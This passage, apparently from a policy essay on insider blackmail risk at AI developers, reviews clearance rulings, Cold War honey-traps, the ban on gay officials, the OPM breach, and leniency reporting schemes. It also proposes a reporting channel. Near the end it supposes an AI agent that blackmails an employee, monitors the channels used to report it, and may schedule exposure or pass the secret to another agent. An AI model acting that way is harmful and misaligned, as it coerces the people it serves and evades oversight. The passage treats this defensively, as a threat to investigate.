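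The reasoning about leverage in *ISCR Case No. 24-02163* (Cefola, 2026) is harder to follow. The government had revoked the applicant's top secret clearance in 2016 because he paid for sex, mostly with foreign nationals. He continued for another eight years and stopped only because he could no longer afford it. That was ample reason to doubt his judgment. But the judge also concluded that he "remains vulnerable to coercion", without explaining whom a blackmailer could still threaten to tell. The man was unmarried, and the government had known about the habit for a decade. Adjudicators may sometimes use vulnerability to coercion as another way to express disapproval. If so, employees have less reason to believe that disclosure will help them.

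In *ISCR Case No. 25-00026* (2026), the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' Appeal Board set a demanding standard for disclosure. The applicant had committed serious sexual offences against a child when he was a teenager. His father, the police and the government knew, and a judge had granted the clearance partly because his "entire family" supposedly did too. The Board reversed the decision, mainly because it found that the judge had played down the offences and failed to explain how the applicant had mitigated them. It also found that the applicant could not claim to have dealt with his vulnerability, because his girlfriend, friends and colleagues did not know the extent of what he had done.

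The scientist got his clearance even though his wife knew nothing about his affair. The most likely reason is that exposure could do less harm in his case. News of a brief affair from 2002 would hurt one person's feelings, while news of the other man's offences could destroy almost all of his relationships.

Honesty also doesn't always reduce the risk from an applicant's foreign ties. In *ISCR Case No. 18-01473*, Goldstein found that an applicant had mitigated the concern about his personal conduct but still denied him a clearance. The applicant still had many contacts in Afghanistan or Pakistan, and his affair with a foreign national continued to create a heightened risk of exploitation.

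These cases cannot be used to estimate how often disclosure succeeds, because neither people whose admissions satisfied the first adjudicator nor people who successfully hid something appear before a judge. The decisions show that judges treat disclosure as one consideration among several. Old, minor and legal conduct is much easier to overcome than recent or repeated offences, even when the person talks about those offences freely.

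### Two men photographed in Moscow

Two Cold War cases show what disclosure can achieve and how much the result depends on who discloses. John Vassall was a clerk in the naval attaché's office at the British embassy in Moscow. In the mid-1950s, Soviet intelligence officers arranged for him to get drunk at a party, photographed him having sex with men, and threatened to expose him. Vassall told nobody at the embassy and began handing over documents. He continued after returning to London to work at the Admiralty, until the police arrested him in 1962. A court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. He had also taken Soviet money and lived well beyond his salary, so fear was not his only reason to keep spying.

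Joseph Alsop was one of the most influential newspaper columnists in Washington. In 1957, while he was visiting Moscow, the KGB photographed him in a hotel room with a man and tried to use the pictures to recruit him. Alsop refused. He told his friend Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador, and left the country. He then wrote a detailed account for the CIA. The KGB could no longer threaten to reveal the encounter to the American government, and Alsop went on writing columns that were strongly hostile to the Soviet Union.

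Vassall would have risked far more by telling the truth than Alsop did. Sex between men was a crime in both Britain and the Soviet Union, and an admission would almost certainly have ended Vassall's career. Telling the embassy would have brought about much of the harm that the Soviets were threatening. Alsop did not work for the government, so it could not dismiss him, and he had powerful friends to turn to. An American official with the same secret would have been in a position much closer to Vassall's, because federal rules at the time treated homosexuality as grounds for dismissal.

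Disclosure removed the threat that mattered most to the KGB's plan, but it did not make Alsop safe from everyone. His account reached the FBI, whose director, J. Edgar Hoover, shared the story with senior officials. Years later, someone sent copies of the photographs to several people in Washington.

Both governments later removed much of the penalty that had made this kind of blackmail possible, which would have helped someone in Vassall's position more than any encouragement to confess. Britain ended its bar on gay people holding the highest clearances in 1991. In the United States, a 1995 executive order banned discrimination based on sexual orientation in clearance decisions, and Directive 4 repeats the principle.

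### British developed vetting

Developed vetting is the British check for people who need frequent, unsupervised access to top secret material. It evolved from positive vetting, the system used in Vassall's day. Applicants complete questionnaires about themselves and their finances, and officials check criminal, credit and Security Service records. A vetting officer then interviews the applicant at length about money, relationships, sexual behaviour, alcohol and drugs, and usually speaks to people who know the applicant well. Holders must report important changes in their circumstances, and officials normally review the clearance within seven years.

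British vetting follows a similar logic to the American system. Officers look for dishonesty and for anything that could expose a person to pressure, and they treat concealment as a serious matter in itself. The biggest practical difference is that developed vetting includes a long personal interview as standard. The officer will ask about affairs, so an applicant does not have to work out whether one is worth raising.

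British applicants know less than Americans about what will happen if they answer truthfully, and mostly have to rely on what the vetting officer tells them. People who lose a clearance can often appeal to an independent panel, but it works in private and does not publish a body of decisions like DOHA's. An American with an old affair to admit can read how a judge treated the scientist and see that the clearance was granted after a long wait.

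## When disclosure leaves the threat in place

The scientist whom Judge Hyams cleared had told the government about his affair but had not told his wife, so anyone who found out could still threaten to tell her. Disclosure can make matters worse if the employer punishes people for what they admit or a thief steals the records. Other threats concern things that nobody could safely disclose or that never happened.

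### An employer is only one audience

In the first example of the blackmail model, H is 100, complying itself does 40 units of harm, and the chance of exposure is 0.8 after refusing and 0.3 after complying. Suppose that 90 of the 100 units of harm from exposure would come from the target's family and only 10 from the employer. If the target tells the employer, and the employer takes the news calmly, H falls to 90. The expected harm is then 72 from refusing and 40 + 27 = 67 from complying, so the target still complies. The largest demand the target would meet falls only from 50 to 45.

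If the employer accounted for 90 units and the family for 10, the same conversation would leave H at 10. The person would then lose 8 units by refusing and 43 by complying. How much disclosure helps therefore depends on whose reaction the person fears, and the employer may be able to learn that only by asking.

A blackmailer may even threaten to expose someone to a foreign police force. Gambino (1979), in *Office of Security Clearance Policy Regarding Homosexuals*, set out the CIA's reasons for refusing clearances to gay people. An attached paper describes Spencer Roberts, a former CIA employee whom the State Department dismissed in 1953 after he admitted homosexual activity. According to a KGB defector, the KGB recruited Roberts in the Soviet Union in 1962, after an "arrest" that involved a homosexual encounter. In the paper, the CIA stresses that the KGB recruited him despite his earlier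 admissions. But Roberts had broken the same Soviet law as Vassall and probably feared a Soviet prison, and his admissions to the State Department could not protect him from that.

One remedy is to tell the other audience too. In 1980 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, suspended the clearance of a linguist, James Shoemaker, after he spoke openly to classmates about being gay. According to the NSA's history of the case, its director let him keep his job on several conditions, including that he tell his family. This condition was meant to reduce the risk of blackmail, according to a newspaper report from that December reprinted in Ghosts of DC's *U.S. Intelligence Community Allowed Gay Employee to Keep Job and Security Clearance*. Shoemaker agreed quickly and went on to a long career at the agency.

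Telling the family may be a poor remedy if they would react badly. In the example, the target could lose 90 units for certain by telling the family, more than the expected loss of 67 from giving in to a blackmailer, who may never appear. A spouse may well take the news better from the employee than from a stranger, in which case telling them makes more sense. But only the employee can judge that. Officials who tried to check for themselves could be very intrusive. Jennings and Stevenson-Yang (1992), in *Gays in the Foreign Service*, report that two State Department agents flew to Dallas to ask an officer's mother whether she knew her son was gay.

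Telling only the employer still has some value, because it makes a later threat easier to report. *Homosexuality and Personnel Security* (Sarbin, 1991), an earlier PERSEREC study, recounts a story about a woman whom foreign agents threatened to expose as a lesbian. She refused and reported them, which meant revealing her secret to the authorities. If the authorities had already known, she would have had less to lose by going to them, even if her family still knew nothing.

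### Rules that create the secret

Employers can also create the blackmail risk that employees' disclosures are meant to remove. The US government did this for more than 40 years by treating gay employees as security risks.

In 1950 a Senate committee investigated whether gay government employees could be blackmailed into revealing secrets. Officials from the CIA, the FBI and military intelligence gave it hypothetical scenarios and one doubtful story about an Austrian intelligence officer from the First World War era. NSA's *The Lavender Scare* quotes the historian David K. Johnson, who concluded that the committee never found a gay American who had revealed state secrets because of blackmail. The committee still declared gay people security risks, and governments cited its report for years. In 1953 President Eisenhower signed Executive Order 10450, which made "sexual perversion" a ground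 for removing federal employees.

From then on, exposure could end a career, which gave blackmailers something to threaten and gay employees good reason to lie. When Kenny Leahman applied to the CIA in 1985, an examiner asked him during a polygraph test whether he was gay. He told Yahoo News that he knew an honest answer would derail his career, so he said no, passed, and kept the secret for almost three decades.

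Disclosing a secret could hurt an employee more than keeping it. In 1982 a CIA employee known in court as John Doe voluntarily told a security officer that he was gay. He passed a polygraph test designed to show whether he had disclosed classified information, but the agency still dismissed him as a security risk. Anyone at the CIA who heard about his dismissal would have learned to keep similar secrets hidden.

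A rough calculation shows how strong that incentive is. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 5% chance of ever facing blackmail over a secret, and would then lose 70 units by complying, as in the first example. The expected loss from staying silent is 3.5 units, ignoring the chance that the employer finds out some other way. Disclosing the secret to an employer that dismisses people for having it might mean a certain loss of 50 units. Almost nobody would choose to disclose, even after many briefings on the dangers of blackmail. An employer that punishes a trait raises H for everyone who has it, including people who would otherwise have talked about it freely.

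Benning Wentworth, who held a secret clearance at Bell Laboratories, was open about being gay. His mother, aunt, colleagues and employer all knew, and he had issued press releases about his clearance hearings, which the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* covered. The Defense Department still withdrew his clearance, partly because it thought he might be coerced. Pratt (1972), in *Wentworth v. Laird*, found no rational connection between Wentworth's homosexuality and any likelihood that he could be coerced. The director of the clearance office, who had worked in the programme for almost 20 years, could not recall any sexually active gay person who had received a clearance.

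The government appealed. In *Gayer v. Schlesinger*, Fahy (1973) upheld the result only because officials had asked Wentworth needlessly intrusive questions about his sex life. Fahy left them free to reconsider his case but required them to consider how widely it was already known that he was gay. The two rulings support the idea that openness makes a person harder to blackmail, but they did not end the policy. As late as 1990, in *High Tech Gays v. Defense Industrial Security Clearance Office*, Brunetti sided with the Defense Department, which investigated every gay applicant more thoroughly.

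### What the audit of 1995 found

The policy ended in stages. In 1975 the Civil Service Commission told agencies to stop denying people jobs for being gay, but security clearance rules remained vague or restrictive until the early 1990s. *Security Clearances* (1995), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, examined what had changed.

Under a 1987 Defense Department regulation, gay applicants had to tell their family and coworkers that they were gay. Officials could deny a clearance to anyone who had not, on the grounds that they were vulnerable to blackmail. GAO described the resulting dilemma, in which nobody had to volunteer their sexual orientation, but anyone who kept it private could lose a clearance for concealing it. According to a letter in the papers of High Tech Gays (1988), a group of Silicon Valley employees, officials moved to withdraw the writer's clearance partly on the grounds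 that not telling a supervisor and coworkers showed poor judgment.

GAO sought cases through more than 30 gay and lesbian publications and by contacting lawyers and campaign groups. It identified 25 people who believed that their orientation had affected their clearance investigations. Eight of them had lost clearances, all before 1991, and GAO concluded that the reason appeared to be concealment rather than orientation. The details support this conclusion for at most five of the eight, who worked for defence contractors and had hidden homosexual activity from investigators, kept their orientation from family and coworkers, or had relationships with foreigners. Three of these five later got their clearances back. Officials gave other reasons for the remaining three cases, including medical problems and criminal behaviour. GAO could count only people who came forward, so its figures do not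 show how common such cases were.

GAO also found no clear link between sexual orientation and espionage. It relied on Sarbin's study, in which six of 117 known American spies were gay. Five of the six had volunteered, and a heterosexual friend had recruited the other. Sarbin attributed their spying mainly to money and resentment. The CIA's 1979 paper counts one of them, the Air Force sergeant Raymond DeChamplain, as a case of homosexual compromise because he claimed after his arrest that the Soviets had threatened to expose him. DeChamplain was deeply in debt and received $3,800 from the KGB, and Sarbin thought money was his main motive, but he could easily have acted out of fear of exposure too. Even the CIA's paper acknowledged that it had few cases.

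President Clinton's executive order of August 1995 formally ended the policy, but some of the old expectation survived. A speaker whom the NSA invited to address its managers told The Advocate (2008) that the agency welcomed gay civilian staff but expected them to be out, because a closeted employee could become a target for blackmail.

The risk of Soviet exploitation was the one reasonable argument for the ban on gay employees. Larry Williamson, a State Department personnel official, told Jennings and Stevenson-Yang that this fear had some basis in the 1950s, when very few people were open about being gay. Lifting the ban would not have protected everyone, because families and neighbours could be cruel whatever the government did. But the ban meant that gay employees also feared losing their careers, and it made reporting a threat far more dangerous for them. Officials at the three foreign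 affairs agencies that Jennings and Stevenson-Yang contacted could not name any gay employee who had faced blackmail.

The same mistake is possible with other traits. An AI developer that dismissed everyone with gambling debts would probably not stop its staff from gambling, but it would give them a strong reason to hide their debts. Some conduct, such as recent theft from an employer, has to have consequences. For anything less serious, an employer should ask whether dismissing people for it would prevent more harm than the resulting secrecy would cause.

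### When someone steals the file

Self-disclosure also produces a written record, which can be stolen. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which then handled most background investigations, announced that hackers had stolen its investigation files. OPM's *Cybersecurity Resource Center* reports that the theft affected 21.5 million people, of whom 19.7 million had applied for an investigation. The other 1.8 million were mostly applicants' spouses or partners, many of whom had presumably never sought a government job.

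The files covered applicants' health, criminal and financial histories, and their relatives and acquaintances. Some included investigators' notes from interviews, and about 5.6 million included fingerprints. The hackers also took the usernames and passwords applicants had used to fill in their forms. A separate theft of personnel records brought the total to about 22.1 million people.

American officials privately blamed China, and the national security adviser, John Bolton, did so publicly in 2018. China denied it. HeraldNet's *CIA pulled officers from Beijing after breach of federal personnel records* reports that senior officials saw the theft as a way to identify spies and find people China could recruit or blackmail.

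The best-documented consequences concern identifying spies. CIA officers often pose as diplomats, but the CIA kept its own clearance records, so a supposed diplomat missing from the stolen files might be a spy (CNNMoney, 2015). The CIA withdrew officers from the Beijing embassy as a precaution. According to *China and Russia cross-referencing OPM data, other hacks to out US spies*, the American counterintelligence chief, William Evanina, said foreign services had "absolutely" used data from breaches to unmask American agents. He was talking about several breaches, so his statement does not show what the OPM files contributed.

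Nobody appears to have publicly traced a case of blackmail to the files. The closest reports concern officials' relatives. Schneier on Security's *How China Uses Stolen US Personnel Data* quotes a Foreign Policy investigation in which a former counterintelligence executive described Chinese and Russian operatives approaching the spouses of American officials. In one case, Chinese operatives tried to entrap an official's wife during a school trip to China. But the investigation dates the first of these approaches to 2012, and it is unclear whether the hackers had the files by then. Arun Vishwanath, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by ClearanceJobs, had seen no sign of anyone using the data.

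This is mildly reassuring. Successful blackmail would stay hidden, but the files cover so many people that a large campaign would probably have led at least a few targets to report threats publicly. China may have found the files more useful for identifying spies, or it may be waiting to use them for blackmail. *Lawmakers propose giving 2015 OPM breach victims identity protection for life* (DiMolfetta, 2026) points out that a junior employee's record becomes more valuable if that person later moves into a sensitive job.

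The government's response mainly addressed identity theft rather than blackmail. OPM signed contracts worth up to $756 million for credit monitoring and identity-theft insurance, according to Government Executive's *10 years after OPM data breach, identity protection benefits for affected feds* (2026). Credit monitoring can alert someone to a fraudulent loan, but it can't warn them that a stranger knows about their affair. OPM planned to end the coverage in September 2026 because it considered an extension too expensive.

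After the theft, disclosure still worked well for people who feared only for their jobs. The thieves could not threaten to tell the government secrets it already knew. And because officials knew what was missing, they could limit the damage, as the Council on Foreign Relations argued at the time. But disclosure does not help the scientist with the affair. A thief could learn from an interview summary like his both what happened and that his wife does not know. For people like him, disclosure leaves most of the harm in place and creates another copy of the secret for someone to steal.

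Protecting such records is slow and expensive. The Defense Department spent $2.4 billion between 2017 and 2024 on a replacement system and on keeping older ones running, and Biometric Update put the likely total at more than $4.6 billion by 2031. An AI developer could not spend anything like that on personnel files. In the 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey, a former member of Anthropic's security team, used the OPM theft to warn AI companies about determined states. A state that could get into a company's network to steal model weights could probably also steal a folder of staff confessions. The company might also misuse the confessions itself.

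The simplest protection is to write less down. A security officer who has discussed an employee's old affair with them may need to record only that the discussion took place and that no further action was necessary. But a later reviewer then cannot check the decision, and a company that wants to treat staff consistently will need some record of its reasons.

### Secrets that cannot safely be told

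Sarbin's list of things that people hide includes bigamy, spouse abuse and unprosecuted felonies. Someone who admits to a serious crime may face prison, and an employer's promise of leniency does not bind the police. The employer may also rightly decide that the person should not have privileged access.

Such a person can still consult a lawyer, who must generally keep a past crime confidential and can sometimes ask prosecutors what they would offer before naming the client. Few people will do this before someone threatens them. For serious crimes, an employer has to rely on background checks, which will find some of them, and on limiting how much damage any one person can do.

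Blackmailers can also use other people's secrets. The Defense Department manual that Brunetti quoted in 1990 warned investigators about "threats directed toward partners" as well as threats to the applicant. An engineer might give in to protect a brother who is in the country illegally, or a partner who has told no one about a past conviction. Disclosing such a secret could harm someone who never agreed to share it, and the OPM theft shows that relatives' information can end up in a foreign government's hands.

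An employer could let staff say that someone might pressure them through a relative, without asking for the details. That would be enough to agree on whom to call if a threat arrives. The employer could not judge how serious the danger is, but anyone who stole the record would have much less to use.

### Fabricated evidence

An employee cannot disclose in advance something that never happened, such as the rape that Russians reportedly invented to threaten the Estonian officer. If the Russian police can arrest the target, an invented charge can lead to a prison sentence even if everyone at home knows it is false.

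When the threat is only exposure, the audience's doubts can lead the target in the model to refuse. Suppose a forged video would do the target 100 units of harm if the audience believed it, and none otherwise. If the target thinks there is a 50% chance that the audience would believe it, H is 50. With the other numbers from the first example, the target expects to lose 40 by refusing and 40 + 15 = 55 by complying, so the target refuses. The target complies only if they think the chance of belief is above 80%. An employer can lower the chance that it will believe the video by promising to check before acting, but it can do little about how a spouse reacts.

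In 2009 Russian websites published a video that appeared to show an American diplomat in Moscow with a prostitute. The American ambassador, John Beyrle, said parts of it were fabricated and publicly supported the diplomat, who stayed in his post. An employer that responds like this shows other staff that their careers could survive a similar threat. The employer has to investigate first, though, because dismissing every compromising video as a fake would protect people who had something real to hide.

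Vetting can make false accusations more powerful if officials treat a denial as concealment. The examiner in Wentworth's case found him open to coercion despite his publicity, partly because he denied an allegation of sexual activity with a high-school student. He was hiding something serious if the allegation was true, but if it was false, his truthful denial counted against him. An employee who expects that treatment has good reason to fear even a weak forgery, and to keep quiet when someone threatens to send it to the security office.

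## Reporting channels that promise leniency

An employee who expects punishment for reporting a threat will probably keep quiet. Leniency channels are meant to prevent this. Aviation regulators and competition authorities have run such channels for decades, though for mistakes and price-fixing rather than blackmail.

### How cheap reporting has to be

In the first example of the blackmail model, the target suffers an average of 80 units of harm by refusing and 70 by complying. Suppose reporting leads to an average of 30 units, counting the chance that the blackmailer exposes the secret anyway, if the employer keeps its promise of leniency, but 90 if the employer dismisses people who report. The target reports in the first case and complies in the second.

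Suppose the target thinks the employer will keep its promise with probability p. The expected loss from reporting is then 30p + 90(1 − p), or 90 − 60p, which is below the loss of 70 from complying when p is more than one third. Modest trust is enough in this case, but small demands require more. If the blackmailer only wants the target to overlook an alert, at a loss of 10, the loss from complying is 10 + 30 = 40, and the target reports only if p is above five sixths. An employer that wants to hear about blackmail while the demands are still minor therefore needs a very believable promise.

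The target must also believe the promise before the threat arrives. Someone with a few hours to decide can't easily ask colleagues how the company treats blackmail victims without raising suspicion. A promise made only after the employer suspects something looks like a trick to get a confession. The employer also needs to commit in advance because, once it has heard an embarrassing story, firing the person may look like the safest way to handle the case, even though it teaches everyone else to stay silent.

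The channel should also cover people who have already given in once. In the earlier example, copying the weights raised the engineer's H from 100 to 200. Suppose the blackmailer makes another demand, and meeting it means a loss of 40. The engineer would lose 160 by refusing and 40 + 60 = 100 by complying. If the channel forgives only people who have done nothing wrong, and the engineer would therefore lose 150 by reporting, the engineer keeps complying. If the channel also covered the copying and reduced that loss to 60, the engineer would report.

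For the target in the earlier example who mainly fears their family's reaction, reporting to a perfectly forgiving employer still leaves an expected loss of 72, slightly more than the expected loss from complying. The employer would also have to offer practical help, such as getting images taken down or helping the employee tell a spouse. If that help cut the chance or the harm of exposure by a third, the expected loss would fall to 48.

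### How pilots report their own mistakes

The longest-running example comes from American aviation. In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and flew into a mountaintop in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

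The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Most aviation organisations opposed it because they did not trust an agency that could punish their members, according to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980). They had some reason for distrust, because the FAA had run an earlier scheme for reporting near misses from 1968 to 1971 and had revoked its promise of immunity after about a year. Reports then fell so sharply that the agency abandoned the scheme.

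In 1976 NASA, the American space agency, took over collecting the reports. It had no power to punish anyone. The number of reports rose about tenfold, although the aviation organisations also began recommending the system to their members, which must have helped.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) gives the current rules. Anyone, including pilots, controllers and mechanics, can send NASA a report with an attached strip that identifies them. NASA may use the strip to contact them with questions. It then stamps the strip with the time, returns it to the sender as proof of filing, and keeps no copy. It also deletes anything in the report that could identify the sender or other people involved.

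The FAA promises not to seek these reports or use them to punish anyone. It can still record a violation it learns about from someone else, such as another pilot, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the person proves they reported the violation to NASA within ten days of committing it, or of when they should have noticed it. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and the FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years.

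The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or conduct that shows a lack of competence. NASA leaves the names on reports of crimes and accidents and sends both to the FAA. It also sends the crime reports to the Justice Department and the accident reports to the national accident investigators.

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has collected over 2.3 million. More flights and online filing probably explain some of the growth, and the number of reports doesn't show how many accidents they prevented. But people would probably not keep filing reports if they thought the promise was worthless, and the FAA says NASA has never breached anyone's confidentiality.

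An AI developer could not adopt these terms unchanged. An engineer who copied model weights for a blackmailer would have acted deliberately and probably committed a crime, so the waiver would not apply. But the developer could keep the independent recipient and the dated receipt, which do not depend on the kind of misconduct.

### Rewarding the first to confess

Competition authorities forgive conduct that is deliberate and criminal. A cartel is a group of companies that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers, and in the United States its members can go to prison. Since 1978, the Justice Department has offered leniency to companies that confess. At first prosecutors kept a good deal of discretion, and only about one company a year applied.

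In 1993 the department made leniency automatic for a company that confesses before an investigation begins and meets the conditions. It also opened a route for companies that confess later, and extended automatic protection to cooperating employees. Applications rose nearly twentyfold, according to *Cornerstones Of An Effective Leniency Program* (Hammond, 2004). Hammond, who directed the department's criminal antitrust enforcement, concluded that "uncertainty in the qualification process will kill an amnesty program". Several things changed at once, so greater certainty may not explain the whole increase, but the earlier programme had barely worked in 15 years.

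Only one company in each cartel can receive full leniency. A rival that confesses hours later can at most negotiate a smaller fine. An applicant can ask for a marker, which holds its place in line while it gathers evidence. Under the rules in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Enforcement*, the company must also report promptly, cooperate fully and try to compensate the victims. It cannot qualify if it coerced others into taking part or was clearly the leader.

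Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so it is hard to establish whether leniency reduces the total number. *The future of leniency programmes* (Lapenta, 2023), written for the OECD, reviews the evidence. One of the studies it covers, by Miller, found that American authorities discovered more cartels immediately after the 1993 change and then fewer, as one would expect if leniency first exposed cartels and then deterred new ones. Another, by Harrington and Chang, found that leniency can increase the number of cartels if it draws investigators away from searching for cartels on their own.

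Applications for cartel leniency in OECD countries fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021. They have partly recovered since, and OECD (2025) counted 383 in 2023 across all the jurisdictions it surveyed, the most since 2016. One possible reason for the fall is that customers can still sue a company for damages after the authorities have granted it leniency. A blackmailed engineer would have a similar problem if the employer offered leniency but the police did not.

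Offering leniency to the first member of a cartel to confess works because each member fears that another will confess first. A lone blackmail victim has no such fear. It could prompt a report if someone had pressured two engineers to get around a two-person rule, since each would know that the other might report. But rewarding only the first would punish whichever was more frightened, so a channel for blackmail victims should offer leniency to both.

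Hammond also argues that leniency depends on severe penalties and a real fear of detection. This applies to blackmail too, since an engineer who ignored an alert and is certain that nobody will notice has less reason to report the lapse.

### What the military offers blackmailed staff

The closest existing examples concern sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish sexual images. According to an Army warning on MilitarySpot, such criminals had extorted over $560,000 from more than 450 known victims in the military. Victims often paid because they feared for their careers.

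Air Force investigators tell victims not to pay, to stop all contact and to preserve usernames, messages, payment instructions and screenshots. Brading's *Sextortion targeting DAF’s youngest members, AFOSI warns* quotes investigator Michael Maddox on airmen who spent thousands of dollars only to face further demands. Maddox tells victims it is not their fault, and the Air Force offers an anonymous tip line. The article contains no promise about discipline or security clearances, which is what a frightened airman would most want to know. An anonymous tip may help investigators, but unlike the aviation strip, it gives the sender no proof of having reported.

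Reporting can still go well. Around 2016 a junior sailor described his case to Myers of Military Times. A scammer had recorded him undressing on a video call and demanded $150. He didn't pay, and told his supervisor and then naval investigators. The scammer tried to contact him once more and then disappeared. The investigators notified the sailor's command, but his leaders never raised the matter with him. Nothing in his account suggests that anyone had promised him this treatment, so he was lucky to have a supervisor he trusted. The investigators had received about 300 reports in four years and had not managed to prosecute any perpetrators, so a report is unlikely to lead to an arrest.

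Staff with security clearances have no firm promise either, since paragraph 2(f) of Directive 4 gives them credit for reporting voluntarily but guarantees nothing.

The American military has made a firmer promise to victims of sexual assault. Under its Safe-to-Report policy, they do not face discipline for minor misconduct that their report reveals, such as underage drinking (Army Resilience Directorate, 2022). DoD's *Safe to Report Slick Sheet* explains that fear of punishment can keep victims from coming forward, which is just as true of sextortion. The policy's main weakness is that commanders decide what counts as minor. Hammond's experience suggests that this uncertainty will deter some of the people the policy is meant to help.

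### Objections to leniency

Leniency can let people escape the consequences of real misconduct. Langhorne Bond, who ran the FAA in 1979, made this argument against the aviation reporting system when one report protected everyone involved in an incident. Bond said that immunity had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in two years, while the agency had completed 324. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Congressman John Burton replied that 28% of the halted cases had stopped because the FAA failed to check with NASA in time.

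Bond wanted to abolish the waiver but agreed to narrow it instead after pilots and controllers protested. It now protects only people who can prove that they filed a report themselves, and the FAA completes its investigation either way. NASA received more than 5,000 reports a year before the change and now receives about that many every two weeks, so narrowing the waiver did not destroy people's trust.

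Staff could also make false or strategic reports. An employee who expects to be caught stealing model weights might invent a blackmailer, and someone working willingly for a foreign service might report a trivial approach to seem trustworthy. An employer can reduce this risk by forgiving only what people report before it finds out another way, asking for the blackmailer's messages, and withdrawing leniency from anyone who lies. Some false reports will still succeed, but even a thief who invents a blackmailer tells the company about the theft, which it might not otherwise have discovered for months.

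People might also give in to a first demand because they know they can confess later. The employer can discourage this by offering better terms to those who report before complying. A strict deadline, like the ten days in aviation, would be risky because on the eleventh day the blackmailer could truthfully tell the victim that it was too late to get help. It would be better to make the terms gradually less generous while always leaving some benefit from reporting.

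The hardest objection is that leniency may conflict with the law, because some employers must pass on what they learn to authorities who aren't bound by the employer's promises. Cleared contractors must report attempted blackmail to the government, and nuclear plant workers must report certain events. NASA handles the same conflict by publishing what it will pass on, so people can decide whether to report before they write anything down. A company could do this too, and could pay for an employee to spend an hour with an independent lawyer before making a report. The lawyer must represent the employee, because the company's own lawyers owe loyalty to the company.

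### What AI whistleblower laws cover

Existing protections for AI whistleblowers are meant mainly for people who want to report their employers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against certain employees who report that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. An engineer's report of being blackmailed would usually be neither kind of report. The act also covers only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, which may leave out many people who can copy model weights.

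The European Union's AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the act, so it has much the same gap. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would come closer to closing it by protecting employees who report security failures that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. A blackmailed engineer could argue that the threat revealed such a failure.

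Even that bill would solve only part of the problem, because protection from retaliation does not replace a promise of leniency. Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish people for making a report, but they do not generally stop an employer from dismissing an engineer for the gambling debts the report reveals, or for ignoring an alert last month at the blackmailer's request.

Company channels can have the same limitation. Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, promised staff an anonymous way to report that the company might not be following the policy. Companies may also help blackmailed staff privately, but employees who don't know about that help can't consider it when deciding how to respond to a threat.

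### A channel for AI developers and critical operators

An outside organisation shared by several companies should receive the reports. NASA already plays this role for pilots and railway workers, and said in a 2025 filing that it was chosen because the public trusts it as a third party between regulator and industry. AI developers could jointly fund a similar body, and operators of power grids and other infrastructure could set one up for each sector. Each body should publish how many people reported threats and what happened to their jobs. Pooling these figures across companies would make it harder to identify the people who reported.

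Removing names would protect an engineer much less than it protects a pilot. If only a dozen people can copy a model's weights, the details of the threat may be enough to identify the victim. The company also has to know which systems to protect. The outside body should therefore explain the terms before it asks for any details, then give the employee a dated receipt that secures those terms, much as a marker does in antitrust. Within a day or two, it would pass the report to a small named team at the company. If a theft seemed imminent, it would warn the company immediately, and it would name the employee if the company could not protect the system otherwise. Employees would need to know this in advance.

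The company could write the following promises into employment contracts, which would make them harder to withdraw.

| When the employee reports | What the company promises | What happens to access |
|---|---|---|
| Before complying | No punishment for a legal secret, or for minor misconduct on a published list | Pause only the powers the blackmailer wants |
| After a small act, such as ignoring an alert | No dismissal or loss of pay if the employee reports promptly; milder discipline than usual if late | Pause all privileged access until a review with a fixed end date |
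| After serious harm, such as copying weights | Legal help, and a letter to prosecutors describing the cooperation; no promise about the job | Remove privileged access immediately |
| After coercing a colleague, or lying in the report | No leniency | Remove privileged access immediately |

Pausing an employee's access protects the company and makes the employee less useful to the blackmailer. But employees will see the pause as a punishment if it costs them money or has no end date. The contractor who told his employer about his suspended clearance eventually went on unpaid leave, and a colleague who heard about that might well have kept quiet in the same situation. A company should therefore keep paying the employee's full salary and give them other worthwhile work. If it also rotated all its staff off privileged access from time to time, a pause would not identify anyone as a blackmail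 victim.

Staff should know how to reach the channel before they need it. Some sextortionists have posed as police officers, and one pretended to be a naval investigator, so the company should give everyone the correct phone number during training and tell them that the channel will never contact them first.

An AI agent that threatens an employee may be able to read the mailbox or chat system the employee would normally use to report the threat, so employees should be able to reach the reporting channel from a personal phone, outside the company's systems. They should not argue with the agent or restart it, because a restart could erase evidence.

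The screenshots the Air Force recommends would not be enough in such a case. Investigators would need to find out whether the agent acted on its own, a person was using its account, or an outsider had planted instructions in an email it read. The security team should first block the agent from sending anything, then save its instructions, the messages and files it opened, the actions it took, its permissions and the exact model version. The team should keep copies where neither the agent nor its usual administrators can alter them. Those records will probably contain the employee's secret, so only the few people investigating the threat should be able to read them.

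Reporting should be more attractive when the company controls the agent, because the company can often stop it before it carries out the threat. If quick action cut the chance of exposure from 0.8 to 0.1, an employee with 90 units to lose at home would see the expected loss there fall from 72 to 9. The company has to act quickly because the agent may already have scheduled an email or passed the secret to another agent. If the agent belongs to an outsider, the company can't switch it off, and the employee is in much the same position as someone facing a human blackmailer.

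## Requiring two people for a dangerous action

A two-person rule can still work when an engineer has completely given in to a blackmailer, whereas a leniency channel helps only if a frightened employee decides to use it.

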